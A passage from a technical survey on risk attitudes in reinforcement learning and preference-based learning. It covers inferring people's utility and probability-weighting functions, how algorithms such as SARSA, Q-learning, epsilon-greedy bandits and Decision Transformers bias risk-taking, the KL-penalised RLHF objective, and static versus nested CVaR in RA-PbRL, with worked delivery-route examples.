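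Here r is the reward, x′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. Ordinary Q-learning changes its estimate by a fraction of y, while the risk-sensitive version uses a fraction of v(y) instead. The function v can be a prospect-theory curve, so a bad surprise can change the estimate more than a good one of the same size.

The delivery agent's risky route, which pays 11 or 0 with equal chance, shows the effect. Suppose bad surprises count k times as much as good ones and v is otherwise linear. The estimate settles where the two balance:

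½ (11 − Q) = ½ · k · Q, so Q = 11 / (1 + k)

With k = 1, the route is worth its average of 5.5. With k = 2, it is worth 3.67, so the agent prefers the safe route, which is worth 5, as it does for any k above 1.2. In this model, the person measures gains and losses against what they expected from the action, whereas CPT users measure them against a fixed reference point.

To infer the parameters of v from behaviour, Ratliff and Mazumdar start with a guess and calculate the Q-values that would result. They assume the person chooses each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its Q-value, and then adjust the parameters to make the demonstrated actions more probable. This adjustment requires the derivatives of the Q-values with respect to the parameters. They prove that, under some conditions on v, repeated updates converge to these derivatives.

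The usual prospect-theory curve does not meet those conditions, because it becomes infinitely steep at the reference point. Ratliff and Mazumdar therefore use a slightly shifted version with a finite slope there. The search can get stuck at a poor solution, so in the main experiments they run it from five random starting points and keep the best result.

The researchers tested the method on simulated agents in a grid world. Each move went in the intended direction 93% of the time and in each of seven other directions 1% of the time. The learner knew the rewards and had to recover the risk attitude from 1,000 trajectories. The researchers measured the total variation distance between the learned and true policies, which is 0 if both policies give each action the same probability and 1 if they never choose the same action. With the shifted curve, the average distance was between 0.010 and 0.013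 for five patterns of risk-taking.

Another experiment tested what happens when the learner assumes the wrong family of curves. An exponential curve was fitted to 10,000 trajectories from an agent with a prospect-theory curve. The distance was 0.054, compared with 0.015 for the correct family. An exponential curve bends the same way everywhere, so it cannot represent an agent that is cautious about gains and bold about losses. The wrong model still reproduced the agent's most likely path, so a designer who checked only typical behaviour would not have noticed the error.

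A second experiment used prices and travel times from Uber in Washington, D.C. A passenger could take a ride at the current price or wait for the price to change. When the price was 1.4 times the normal rate, waiting three minutes gave a 35% chance of the normal rate and a 24% chance of a higher price. The method recovered the passengers' policies closely, with average distances of 0.013 or less. But the researchers simulated the passengers, so the experiment does not show that the method can recover real people's risk attitudes.

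### When different attitudes explain the same behaviour

Lazzati and Metelli use a simpler model of the person. They assume that the person chooses a policy π to maximise

E[ U(r₁ + r₂ + … + r_H) ]

where r₁ to r_H are the rewards over H steps and U is an increasing utility function of their total. Because U applies to the total, the person's choices can depend on how much they have already earned, which Ratliff and Mazumdar's model does not allow unless the state records it. But the model has no probability weights, so it would misread the user who treats 1% as 5.7%.

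Lazzati and Metelli use the term "utility learning" for the problem of inferring U from demonstrations when the reward is already known. This is impossible in a deterministic environment, because the same plans are optimal under every increasing U. A risk-averse person and a risk-seeking person would behave identically, so more demonstrations would not help tell them apart.

Randomness in the environment makes the problem easier but does not solve it. In one of their examples, the demonstrator can choose action A, which gives a total of 0, 0.25, 0.75 or 1 with equal chance, or action B, which gives 0.25 or 0.75 with equal chance. The demonstrator chooses A. With U(0) set to 0, this shows only that U(1) is at least U(0.25) + U(0.75), a condition that very different utility functions satisfy. The table compares two of them after the environment changes so that B gives a 30% chance of 1 and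 otherwise nothing.

| | First utility function | Second utility function |
|---|---|---|
| U(0.25) | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| U(0.75) | 0.02 | 0.99 |
| U(1) | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| Expected utility of A | 0.505 | 0.748 |
| Expected utility of the new B | 0.597 | 0.597 |
| Choice in the changed environment | B | A |

Both functions fit the demonstrations perfectly but predict opposite choices once the probabilities change. Lazzati and Metelli prove that this can also happen when the rewards change.

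The ambiguity can also lead an agent to choose badly in the original environment. Suppose a demonstrator takes a certain total of 0.5 instead of a 9% chance of 1. This behaviour fits a utility function that makes the two options equal, so an agent that learned this function might take the gamble. It also fits a function with U(0.5) = 1.099 and U(1) = 1.1. If that is the demonstrator's real utility function, the gamble is worth only 0.099 to them, and an agent that takes it loses 91% of the utility they would have got from the certain option.

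Demonstrations in several environments reduce the problem, because a utility function has to explain all of them. Lazzati and Metelli prove that if the learner could see all of a person's best deterministic policies in every possible environment, only one utility function would remain. The proof uses a method from economics called the standard gamble. The learner offers a certain total x against a gamble with probability q of a higher total and otherwise a lower one, and varies q until the person is willing to take either. At that point,

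U(x) = q · U(higher total) + (1 − q) · U(lower total)

Three gambles of this kind determine U(1), and one more determines the utility of any other total. For the demonstrator who chose a certain 0.5 over a 9% chance of 1, the learner would keep raising the chance of winning until the demonstrator switched to the gamble. If that happened at 50%, U(0.5) would be half of U(1), which would rule out both of the functions above.

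This works because the learner controls the probabilities. A PbRL designer could also control them when asking the user to compare lotteries. The theorem requires unlimited environments and a demonstrator who never makes mistakes, so it shows that the information exists but not how much data a real learner would need.

### Learning a utility function from limited data

Lazzati and Metelli also provide two algorithms for limited data. The first, CATY-UL, tests whether a proposed utility function fits the demonstrations. In each environment, it calculates the highest expected utility any policy could achieve under the proposed function and subtracts what the demonstrator achieved. It accepts the function if these shortfalls total less than a chosen limit.

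The second, TRACTOR-UL, searches for a utility function that fits the demonstrator's behavior. It starts from a guess, finds the best policy under that guess, and compares how often the policy and the demonstrator reach each total reward. It then lowers the utility of totals the policy reaches more often than the demonstrator does, and raises the utility of totals the policy reaches less often. After every change, it adjusts the function so that utility never falls as reward rises and the slope never exceeds a set limit.

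Both algorithms round totals to a grid of values to keep the number of possible totals manageable. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the algorithms work given enough data, but the amount required can be large. For TRACTOR-UL, halving the allowed error multiplies the number of demonstrations the guarantee requires by about 16. Finding one function that fits also doesn't resolve the ambiguity. On one human participant's data, the algorithm found different functions depending on its initial guess.

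That participant was one of 15 members of their laboratory, who described what they would do in a game with four levels and five moves. Players started on the second level. On each move they could collect a base payment and stay where they were, collect twice as much with a one-in-five chance of dropping a level, or collect nothing for a one-in-three chance of moving up. The base payment was 30 euros on the second level and 500 on the top one. Ten of the 15 gave answers that depended on how much they had already earned, which a model with a utility function of total earnings can explain and standard models cannot.

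The researchers then used four utility functions to measure how far each person's expected utility fell short of the best possible. The fourth function came from that person's answers to eight standard gambles, in which they chose between a guaranteed amount and a chance of winning 5,000 euros.

| Utility function | Average shortfall |
|---|---|
| Square root (risk-averse) | 13% |
| The person's own standard gambles | 22% |
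| Linear (risk-neutral) | 28% |
| Square (risk-seeking) | 45% |

Lazzati and Metelli conclude that square-root utility describes the participants better than the linear utility of standard methods, but the measure favours the square root. A careless player who earned 72% of the best possible amount in a game without any chance would have a shortfall of 28% under linear utility, 15% under the square root and 48% under the square, close to the reported averages. Ordinary mistakes could therefore produce most of the difference between these three functions, even if the participants were risk-neutral.

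The functions derived from standard gambles did worse than the generic square root for 12 of the 15 participants. Lazzati and Metelli suggest that people cannot consistently apply the risk attitude they show in a single gamble to a sequence of decisions, and that the square root may happen to suit this particular game. For two participants, all four functions had a shortfall of 1% or less, so these participants' behaviour in the game revealed almost nothing about their attitude to risk.

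## How the choice of reinforcement learning algorithm changes the risks taken

Suppose the delivery agent's learned return is the square root of the payment, as its user would want. The safe route then has the higher expected return, and any algorithm that maximises expected return should find it. But real algorithms learn from limited trial and error, and many maximise something slightly different from expected return. Two agents with the same reward can therefore take different risks.

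Differences in risk-taking caused by exploration usually shrink with more training, as the agent gathers data and makes fewer random choices, but those caused by the quantity that the algorithm maximises remain however long training lasts.

### Walking beside a cliff

The best-known example comes from *Q-learning*, a section of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning. An agent starts in the bottom-left corner of a grid with 4 rows and 12 columns and must reach the bottom-right corner. The ten cells between the two corners are a cliff. The agent loses 1 point for each move and 100 points for stepping off the cliff, which also sends it back to the start. Nothing in the environment is random, but the agent explores using an ε-greedy rule with ε = 0.1. It takes the action with the highest estimated value 90% of the time and otherwise moves in a random direction.

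Sutton and Barto compare Q-learning with SARSA, named after the sequence state, action, reward, state, action. Both update their estimate Q(s, a) of an action's return after every step:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ · max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ]

SARSA: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η [ r + γ · Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s′ is the next state and η is the step size. Q-learning uses the value of the best action available in s′, while SARSA uses the value of a′, the action the agent takes there, which is sometimes random.

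In a cell beside the cliff and six moves from the goal, moving right is worth −6 to an agent that makes no further random moves. Moving up or left is worth −8, and stepping down is worth −113, because the agent loses 100 points and then needs 13 moves from the start. Q-learning values the cell at −6. With ε = 0.1, the agent picks each of the three wrong directions 2.5% of the time, so the values that SARSA uses for this cell average −8.8. The two algorithms differ in this way at every cell along the edge, and the differences add up.

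Q-learning therefore learns the path along the edge, and SARSA learns a longer path through the upper part of the grid. The table compares the edge path with a path along the top row. The figures for ε = 0.1 are rough estimates that allow for random moves.

| Path | Return without exploration | Average return at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Along the edge | −13 | about −50 |
| Along the top row | −17 | about −22 |

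SARSA is as risk-neutral as Q-learning, even though it looks cautious here. Both maximise average return, but SARSA does so for an agent that sometimes moves at random, and Q-learning for one that never does. A guaranteed penalty of about 2.7 points for each step beside the cliff would keep SARSA away from the edge just as effectively as a 2.5% chance of falling.

The difference disappears as exploration decreases. The path one row farther from the edge takes two extra moves. By a first-order estimate, it prevents enough falls to make up for them only while ε is above about 0.8%. Sutton and Barto note that if ε decreases gradually, both algorithms converge to the optimal policy. *On-Policy Learning*, a section of David Poole and Alan Mackworth's textbook, gives values for a similar task, in which going up is the shorter way but leads to a state where random moves are dangerous.

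| Algorithm | Value of going right | Value of going up | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 19.48 | 23.28 | Up |
| SARSA, 20% exploration | 9.27 | 7.90 | Right |
| SARSA, 10% exploration | 13.04 | 13.95 | Up |

Which algorithm suits a user depends on how the agent will behave after training. If a robot stops exploring once it is in use, SARSA's detour wastes time. If the agent will keep choosing at random, as language models usually do when they sample words, the risk of random mistakes remains and training should account for it.

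### Overestimating noisy actions

Q-learning can also make an agent take too many gambles. In another of Sutton and Barto's examples, an agent can go right and finish with a reward of 0, or go left to a state with many actions. The rewards of those actions average −0.1, with a standard deviation of 1, so going right is better.

The update for going left uses the highest of the estimated values in the next state, and the highest of several noisy estimates is usually too high. If the agent has tried each of ten such actions once, the highest of its ten estimates will average about 1.44, although each action's true value is −0.1. Sutton and Barto call this maximisation bias. In their simulation, averaged over 10,000 runs, Q-learning at first went left far more often than right. Even in the long run, it went left about 5% more often than optimal.

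That remaining error comes from the fixed step size of 0.1, which keeps the estimates fluctuating. Q-learning converges to the correct values if the step size shrinks at a suitable rate. Double Q-learning corrects the error faster by keeping two sets of estimates based on different experiences. It uses one set to pick the best action and the other to estimate that action's value, so a lucky result in the first set doesn't inflate the estimate in the second. In the simulation, this removed almost all of the bias.

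### How ε-greedy learning comes to avoid variance

*Risk Preferences of Learning Algorithms* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2022) reports a bias in the opposite direction. It studies a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses between the same actions, with no states to track. Lever A always pays 0, and lever B pays 1 or −1 with equal chance. An ε-greedy agent records the average payment from each lever and usually pulls the one with the higher average. Both levers have the same expected payment, so a risk-neutral algorithm should pull each of them half the time. But Haupt and Narayanan prove that the probability that the agent pulls lever A approaches 1.

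This happens because the agent pulls lever B more often when it overestimates the lever's value than when it underestimates it. After a run of good luck, lever B has the higher average, so the agent pulls it almost every round and the average soon falls back towards 0. After a run of bad luck, the agent pulls lever B only when it explores, so the average can stay too low for a very long time.

The strength of the effect follows from a standard result about random walks. Let q₊ be the chance of pulling lever B in a round when its average is above 0, and q₋ the chance when its average is below 0. In the long run, the probability that the average is above 0 is

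√q₋ / (√q₊ + √q₋)

With ε fixed at 0.1, q₊ is 95% and q₋ is 5%, so lever B is ahead only 19% of the time and the agent pulls it in about 22% of rounds. With ε fixed at 0.01, the agent pulls it in about 7% of rounds. Reducing exploration narrowed the difference between SARSA and Q-learning, but here it strengthens the bias.

The theorem requires exploration to fall to zero, but slowly enough that the agent never stops exploring (the sum of the exploration rates must be infinite). One of the best actions must have a guaranteed reward, and the others must have symmetrically distributed rewards. In simulations, Haupt and Narayanan found that the agent still favoured less variable actions when no action had a guaranteed reward, though it no longer chose the least variable one every time.

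If two actions have exactly the same expected utility, the user doesn't mind which one the agent takes, so a permanent preference for the safer one does no harm. That preference harms the user when the risky action has higher expected utility. The algorithm eventually finds the better action, but Haupt and Narayanan's simulations show that the bias can persist for a long time first.

For example, suppose a delivery agent's user is risk-neutral and so prefers a risky route with an average reward of 5.5 to a safe route with a certain reward of 5. If the first risky trip yields nothing, the agent wrongly favors the safe route. A reward of 11 on the next risky trip would raise the observed average to 5.5 and correct the mistake. But if the agent explores with probability 1/t on trip t, exploration sends it down the risky route fewer than four times on average in 1,000 trips, mostly near the beginning.

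Denrell's earlier article *Adaptive Learning and Risk Taking* shows that this kind of sampling can also produce risk-seeking when the uncertain option is negatively skewed, meaning that it usually does slightly better than its average and occasionally does much worse. A learner that has not yet experienced the rare loss overestimates the option. Many safety problems have this skew, so uneven sampling can't be relied on to make an agent careful about accidents.

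Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, proves that a negative bias remains even when a learner samples a worse-looking option less often instead of avoiding it entirely. The mechanism is therefore relevant beyond ε-greedy, since many reinforcement learning algorithms lower an action's probability gradually. Most learners that update their beliefs by Bayes' rule also underestimate the option's value.

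### Two corrections

Haupt and Narayanan give two ways to make ε-greedy risk-neutral. The first divides each payment by the square root of the probability with which the agent chose that action, so results from rarely chosen actions count for more. The square root equalises the variance because an action with probability π contributes r/√π in a fraction π of rounds, and π × (r/√π)² = r² for every π. Lever B's total then moves equally fast above and below 0.

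Dividing by the full probability instead of its square root would give an unbiased estimate of each action's value, but in simulations it made the algorithm risk-seeking. The proof for the square-root correction covers only two actions, each with an average payment of 0 and one of them certain, and it requires exploration to fall more slowly than 1/√t. In simulation, the correction stopped working when a third, worse action was added.

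The second correction adds a bonus to the estimate for each action:

average payment + ρ √( log t / N )

where t is the number of rounds so far, N is the number of times the agent has chosen the action, and ρ sets the size of the bonus. After 1,000 rounds with ρ = 2, an action tried 10 times gets a bonus of 1.66 and one tried 500 times gets 0.24. The agent therefore returns to an action that had an unlucky start. This works for any number of equally good actions, provided ρ is large enough. In the simulations, ρ = 2 gave nearly risk-neutral behaviour and ρ = 0.02 did not.

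A later version of the work, *Algorithmic Risk Aversion and Recommendation-Mediated Demand* (Haupt and Narayanan, 2026), applies the argument to recommender systems. The algorithm avoids a product when measurements of its quality are noisy, even if the quality itself is constant. A learned reward that is noisy for one kind of behaviour could similarly make an agent avoid that behaviour, even if it carries no risk for the user.

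### Weighting good and bad surprises differently

A designer can also build a risk attitude into the algorithm on purpose, by training the agent with the risk-sensitive Q-learning that Ratliff and Mazumdar used to infer people's risk attitudes. This form of risk-sensitive temporal-difference learning replaces the prediction error δ, the term in square brackets in the Q-learning update, with u(δ):

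Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + η · u(δ)

Shen and colleagues take one simple choice of u from earlier work by Oliver Mihatsch and Ralph Neuneier. It multiplies positive errors by 1 − κ and negative errors by 1 + κ, where κ lies between −1 and 1. A positive κ gives more weight to outcomes that are worse than expected.

Bad surprises then count (1 + κ)/(1 − κ) times as much as good ones. If returns are measured in money, the delivery agent's risky route is worth 5.5 (1 − κ) under the balance worked out earlier, so the agent takes the safe route once κ exceeds 1/11, or about 0.09. At κ = 0.5, the risky route is worth 2.75, which equals the square-root user's certainty equivalent.

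This effect persists with more training. Shen and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the risk-sensitive values if the agent keeps trying every action in every state, the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and the slope of u stays between two positive bounds.

The match with the square-root user is only partial. At κ = 0.5, the agent values an even chance of 100 or 400 at 175, like the earlier user with linear utility and r(p) = p², and not at the square-root user's 225. For two outcomes, the rule amounts to replacing the probability p of the better one with

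w(p) = p(1 − κ) / [ p(1 − κ) + (1 − p)(1 + κ) ]

which turns 50% into 25% when κ = 0.5. It is a form of probability weighting and not a curved utility for money. Adding a sure amount to every outcome raises the value of a lottery by exactly that amount, so the agent also can't become more willing to gamble as its earnings grow.

The rule applies this weighting at every step, so the agent's caution depends on how many steps a gamble takes to settle. Suppose a route has a 25% chance of paying 11 and otherwise pays nothing. If the agent learns the result in a single step, the route is worth 1.10 at κ = 0.5. If the result depends on two coin tosses, one after the other, the route is worth 0.69. A user who cares only about the final payment would value both the same. Changing how finely a simulator divides time could therefore change the risks the agent takes.

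This method can count a risk attitude twice, as CVaR did earlier. With a square-root return and an upper prize of 30, any κ above 0.18 makes the agent refuse the gamble its user wants.

Shen and colleagues tested whether the risk-sensitive rule describes how people learn. Thirty subjects played 80 rounds of an investment game with three linked decisions per round. The researchers fitted three models to each subject's choices and compared them using the Bayesian information criterion, a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. Relative to ordinary Q-learning, the risk-sensitive rule improved the score by 500, and a model that transformed the rewards instead of the errors improved it by 23. Most subjects were risk-averse about positive errors and risk-seeking about negative ones. This result is about how people learn from surprises, and they might not want an agent to learn that way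 on their behalf.

The weights 1 − κ and 1 + κ have no simple formula in terms of mean and variance. Delétang, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2021), in *Model-Free Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, replace them with a smooth S-shaped function of the error. If the targets follow a normal distribution, the estimate settles at

mean + (b/2) × variance

where a negative b makes the agent risk-averse. In their tests the estimates were accurate for normally distributed data. For uniformly distributed data they settled on other values, although a higher b still gave a higher estimate.

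### The penalty for leaving a reference policy

For a single prompt with possible responses y, the usual RLHF objective for language models, with its penalty for drifting away from a reference model, is

E[ r(y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref), where KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y) log [ π(y) / π_ref(y) ]

To find the best policy, define

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β ) / Z, with Z = Σ π_ref(y) exp( r(y)/β )

Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β log [ π*(y) / π_ref(y) ] + β log Z. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

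β log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the best policy. It multiplies the reference probability of each response by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward.

The highest achievable value of the objective is β log Z, or

β log E_ref[ exp( r(y)/β ) ]

where the average is over responses from the reference model. This is an exponential average of reward, with the same form as a certainty equivalent for someone who seeks risk. It is tempting to conclude that the penalty makes the trained model risk-seeking.

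The delivery example shows why that doesn't follow. The two routes can be treated as two responses, each with its expected square-root return as its reward, 2.24 for the safe route and 1.66 for the risky one. If the reference policy picks each route half the time and β = 1, the exponential average is 1.99, slightly above the ordinary average of 1.95, because the new policy takes the better route, here the safe one, more often. The agent controls which route it takes, so it can respond to a higher reward by choosing that route more often, without relying on luck.

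Randomness in a route's return has no such effect, because the formula uses only the expected return of each route. A route that always gave a return of 1.66 would get the same probability as the gamble. In a task with many steps, the policy cannot change how the environment responds to an action, so the response probabilities are the same under π and π_ref and cancel in the penalty.

Delétang and colleagues use the same algebra with a different meaning. In their version, the distribution that changes describes what will happen, and an adversary can shift it against the agent or in its favour. This shift represents an attitude to uncertainty about the environment. They note earlier work that uses separate temperatures for the agent's actions and its observations, so a designer can set each independently.

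The penalty can still change how much risk an agent takes, because it keeps the agent's behaviour close to the reference policy's. The agent's reward favours the safe route, and the table gives the probability that the trained agent takes the risky one.

| Reference policy takes the risky route | With β = 1 | With β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of the time | 36% | 0.3% |
| 90% of the time | 83% | 2.7% |

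Further training at the same β would not lower these figures, because they describe the optimum. A cautious reference policy would have the opposite effect and could keep an agent from taking gambles its user wants.

### Mistaking luck for control

The exponential average does become an attitude to risk if an algorithm applies it to events the agent can't control. Levine (2018), in *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference*, explains how this happens in a family of methods that treat decision-making as statistical inference. At every step, these methods add an imaginary observation whose probability of being favourable rises exponentially with the reward. They then assume that all the observations were favourable and infer which actions the agent probably took.

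In a deterministic environment this gives sensible results. In a random one, the value of an action becomes

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + log E[ exp( V(s′) ) ]

where V(s′) is the value of the next state. An outcome with a very high value can dominate the average even if bad outcomes are likely. Levine describes the resulting values as optimistic and the behaviour as risk-seeking.

When the delivery agent's reward is the square-root return, the risky route has an expected return of 1.66, but its value under this formula is log(½ e^3.32 + ½ e^0), or 2.66. The safe route's value is 2.24. If the agent chooses each route with a probability proportional to the exponential of its value, it takes the risky one 60% of the time, even though the reward represents its user's risk attitude perfectly. Under the reference-policy penalty with β = 1 and an even reference policy, the figure was 36%. The two calculations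 use the same rewards and exponential function, but the one with the penalty averages over the van's luck before taking the exponential, and this one averages afterward.

The cause is an error of inference. Assuming that everything went well makes favourable outcomes look more likely than they are, so the method plans as if the van will be lucky. Levine's remedy is to hold the environment's probabilities fixed and let only the agent's actions change. The formula then becomes

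Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ V(s′) ]

and the optimism disappears. This corrected form is the basis of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, which rewards an agent for keeping its choices varied as well as for its return.

Return-conditioned policies, such as the Decision Transformer, have a similar flaw. Such a policy learns from a fixed set of recorded trajectories to predict which action came before a given return. To use it, the designer specifies a high return and the agent takes the predicted action. *You Can't Count on Luck* (Paster, McIlraith and Ba, 2022) shows that this fails in random environments, however much data the policy is trained on, because some of the high returns came from luck.

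In the paper's simplest example, one action always pays 1 and two others are gambles that lose money on average. One of the gambles pays 1 half the time but averages −2.5. If the data contain each action equally often, a third of the trajectories that earned 1 came from this gamble. A policy that imitates all the trajectories that earned 1 therefore chooses this gamble a third of the time and earns −0.17 on average, although the safe action would always earn 1.

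The delivery agent would do worse, because only the risky route ever yields a return of 11, and an agent that targets the highest return on record always takes that route. Square-root rewards don't change this, since they relabel those trips from 11 to 3.32, which is still the highest return on record. Every increasing utility function preserves the order of the outcomes, so none could make this agent choose the safe route when it targets the maximum.

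Paster and colleagues prove that a policy of this kind can reliably reach a target only if knowing that a trajectory reached it gives no extra information about how the environment behaved. A route's average return meets this condition, but a return of 11 does not, because a van that got 11 must have been lucky.

Their method, ESPER, uses such averages. A neural network sorts trajectories into groups, and training penalises any grouping that helps a second network predict what the environment did next. Training also encourages groupings that reveal which actions the agent took. ESPER then averages the returns in each group and trains a policy to predict actions from those averages. If the groups matched the two delivery routes, their average square-root returns would be 2.24 and 1.66, and asking for the higher one would lead to the safe route.

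The table compares ESPER with the Decision Transformer and with conservative Q-learning (CQL), which estimates the values of actions from recorded data. It gives the highest average performance each method reached, on a scale where 1 is the maximum possible.

| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Connect Four against a random opponent model | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
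| 2048, a puzzle with random tiles | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

Conservative Q-Learning (CQL) avoided the bad gambles because it averages over outcomes, but it did worse than the Decision Transformer at Connect Four. The gambling result is the clearest evidence about risk, since performance in the two games also depends on skill. Each result comes from only three training runs.

### Algorithms in preference-based systems

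Christiano and colleagues trained their preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) agents with advantage actor-critic and trust region policy optimisation. Both algorithms adjust the policy using returns from the agent's own behaviour, including its random choices, and in this respect they resemble SARSA. PEBBLE, a 2021 system for simulated robots, uses soft actor-critic, a maximum-entropy method. RLHF for language models has often used proximal policy optimisation with a reference-policy penalty. Haupt and Narayanan's theorem does not apply directly to any of these algorithms, because they analysed an ε-greedy bandit algorithm.

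In PbRL, uneven sampling can also cause lasting errors in the learned reward. In the procedure of Christiano and colleagues, the user compares clips of the agent's current behaviour. If an unlucky start makes the agent avoid the risky route, the user sees fewer clips of it. An error in that route's learned reward could then persist, like an error in its estimated value, because the agent rarely tries the route. This follows from the procedure, but the experiments described here did not test it.

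Those experiments also leave the size of any effect in PbRL uncertain. Sutton and Barto, and Paster and colleagues, made the right comparison by changing the algorithm while keeping the task and reward the same. But they used known rewards and reported average returns, not how much risk the agents accepted. The usual benchmarks would hide much of the difference in risk, because Atari games and simulated locomotion are deterministic or nearly so, as Paster and colleagues point out. Christiano and colleagues used both kinds of task in their experiments.

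A direct test would be to fit one reward model to one set of answers, train agents on it with several algorithms, and measure their choices with exploration turned off. In the delivery task with a square-root return, every agent should switch to the risky route when the upper prize passes 20. If the agents trained with one algorithm switched at 15 and those trained with another at 30, the user's answers could not explain the difference, because they would be the same for every agent.

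## Training the policy on an explicit risk measure

Some users rank policies by conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average outcome over the worst fraction α of cases, and no reward function can make expected reward agree with them in every environment. To serve such a user, a designer can keep the reward fitted to the user's comparisons and change the agent's objective. Instead of the expected learned return, the agent maximises

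J(π) = ρ[ R̂(τ) ], with τ drawn by running π in the environment,

where ρ is a risk measure, a rule that turns a lottery over returns into a single number.

This adapts to new environments better than a modified reward does. In the earlier example of a customer who sometimes offers the delivery van a contract worth 20, a designer could reproduce CVaR by rewarding payments only up to a cap, but the right cap depended on how often contracts came. An algorithm that maximises CVaR can find the cap itself with a standard formula:

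CVaR(R) = max over b of { b − (1/α) · E[ max(b − R, 0) ] }

Here b is a threshold, and the expectation is the average shortfall below it. At α = 0.5, b = 5 reaches the maximum if contracts never come, and b = 11 does if they come half the time. These are the same caps as before, but the designer no longer has to work them out.

### Applying the measure once or at every step

A static risk measure applies ρ once, to the distribution of the whole trajectory's return. A nested risk measure applies ρ at every step, to the values that the next step might have. Zhao, Aguilar Escamill and colleagues (2024), in *RA-PbRL*, give a recursion for each that works when the reward scores only complete trajectories. Let h be the history so far, a the action that the policy takes, and s′ the next state. The nested recursion is

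V(h) = ρ[ V(h, a, s′) ], with s′ drawn from P(s′ | s, a)

V(τ) = R̂(τ) for a complete trajectory τ

The static recursion works backwards through whole distributions. If F(x | h) is the probability that the final return will be at most x, then

F(x | h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · F(x | h, a, s′)

value of the policy = ρ[ F(· | start) ]

Suppose the van can take a short job that pays 5 for certain or a long job whose pay depends on traffic, which is heavy or light with equal chance. The long job pays 4 or 8 in heavy traffic and 12 or 16 in light traffic, again with equal chance. Static CVaR at α = 0.5 averages the worst half of the four payments, 4 and 8, so the long job is worth 6 and the agent takes it. Nested CVaR first values the long job at 4 in heavy traffic and 12 in light traffic. The worst half of those two values is 4, so the agent takes the short job.

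| Job | Static CVaR at α = 0.5 | Nested CVaR at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Certain payment of 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 4, 8, 12 or 16, resolved in two stages | 6 | 4 |
| 4, 8, 12 or 16, resolved in one stage | 6 | 6 |

The last two jobs offer the same lottery over payments, but the nested measure values them differently. It also becomes more conservative as the number of stages grows. If six fair coin tosses determine the payment and each sequence of tosses pays a different amount, nested CVaR at α = 0.5 depends only on the worst outcome, which has a 1 in 64 chance. The static measure would better suit a user who cares only about the final payment. *Ergodic Risk Measures* (Rojas and Lee, 2025) also describes static measures as easier to interpret.

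The advantage of nested measures is time consistency, meaning new information never reverses the agent's ranking of two prospects. Static CVaR lacks it. When contracts come half the time, the static agent plans to take the risky route if no contract arrives, because that plan has a CVaR of 5.5, compared with 5 for planning to take the safe route. If it recalculates CVaR after learning there is no contract, it switches to the safe route. To follow its original plan, it must remember the threshold of 11 and minimise the expected shortfall below it, which is 5.5 on the risky route and 6 on the safe one. In a longer task, it must also subtract the rewards it has already collected from the threshold. A nested agent would choose the safe route both before and after hearing about the contract.

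### How RA-PbRL works

RA-PbRL applies either kind of measure to preference-based reinforcement learning (PbRL) when the agent initially knows neither the user's reward nor the environment's probabilities. Zhao and colleagues give each complete trajectory the score

r(τ) = w · φ(τ)

where φ(τ) is a list of numbers describing the trajectory and w is a list of unknown weights. If φ counts how often each state–action pair occurs, the score is an ordinary sum of Markovian rewards. If φ records whether the van collected no payment, one or two, the score can give the second payment less value than the first. The designer chooses φ in advance, and that choice determines whether the reward can carry any curvature.

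Comparisons of whole trajectories do not show how a score divides into rewards for individual steps. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues require the risk measure to depend only on the trajectory's score. In each round, the algorithm then takes four steps:

1. It estimates the environment's transition probabilities from the moves so far and keeps every set of probabilities close enough to the estimate. The permitted distance shrinks with the square root of the number of times the agent has tried an action in a state, so halving it takes four times as many tries.
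2. It fits w to the user's answers by least squares, assuming a known formula such as Bradley–Terry for how scores produce answers. It keeps every reward that predicts nearly the same answers as the best fit.
3. It discards policies that can no longer be optimal. A policy survives if, against each rival, some reward and some probabilities that remain possible give it at least as high a risk-adjusted value.
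4. From the surviving policies, it picks the two whose values could differ most, runs each one once, and asks the user which trajectory is better.

The user's answers therefore determine the values of outcomes, and the agent's experience determines their probabilities. The designer supplies the risk measure, which must have the form

Φ(X) = ∫ F⁻¹(u) dG(u), for u from 0 to 1

Here F⁻¹(u) is the u-quantile of the return, the level that the return stays at or below with probability u. The function G rises from 0 to 1 and sets the weight of each quantile. G(u) = u gives the ordinary mean. For CVaR, G(u) is u/α up to α and 1 after that. For the earlier user with linear utility and Buchak's risk function r(p) = p², G(u) = 1 − (1 − u)². This G puts a weight of 0.75 on the worse half of outcomes, which gives the delivery agent's risky route a value of 2.75. But G cannot be infinitely steep anywhere,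 which rules out the Prelec formula for probability weighting.

### Guarantees and experiments

Zhao and colleagues measure regret, which is how far the two policies in each round fall short of the best policy's risk-adjusted value, added up over K rounds. For static CVaR, their upper bound grows in proportion to

(1/α) · √K · (S² A H^1.5 + d)

apart from logarithms, where S is the number of states, A the number of actions, H the number of steps and d the number of features in φ. Because √K grows more slowly than K, the average regret per round falls towards zero. Lowering α from 0.40 to 0.05 makes the bound eight times larger, so the same guaranteed average takes about 64 times as many rounds.

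The nested bound also depends on rare events. It includes a factor of 1/√p, where p is the smallest positive probability with which any policy reaches any state. If p is 1 in 10,000, this factor is 100. A similar factor applies to rarely seen features of trajectories, and Zhao and colleagues construct hard cases in which both factors are unavoidable.

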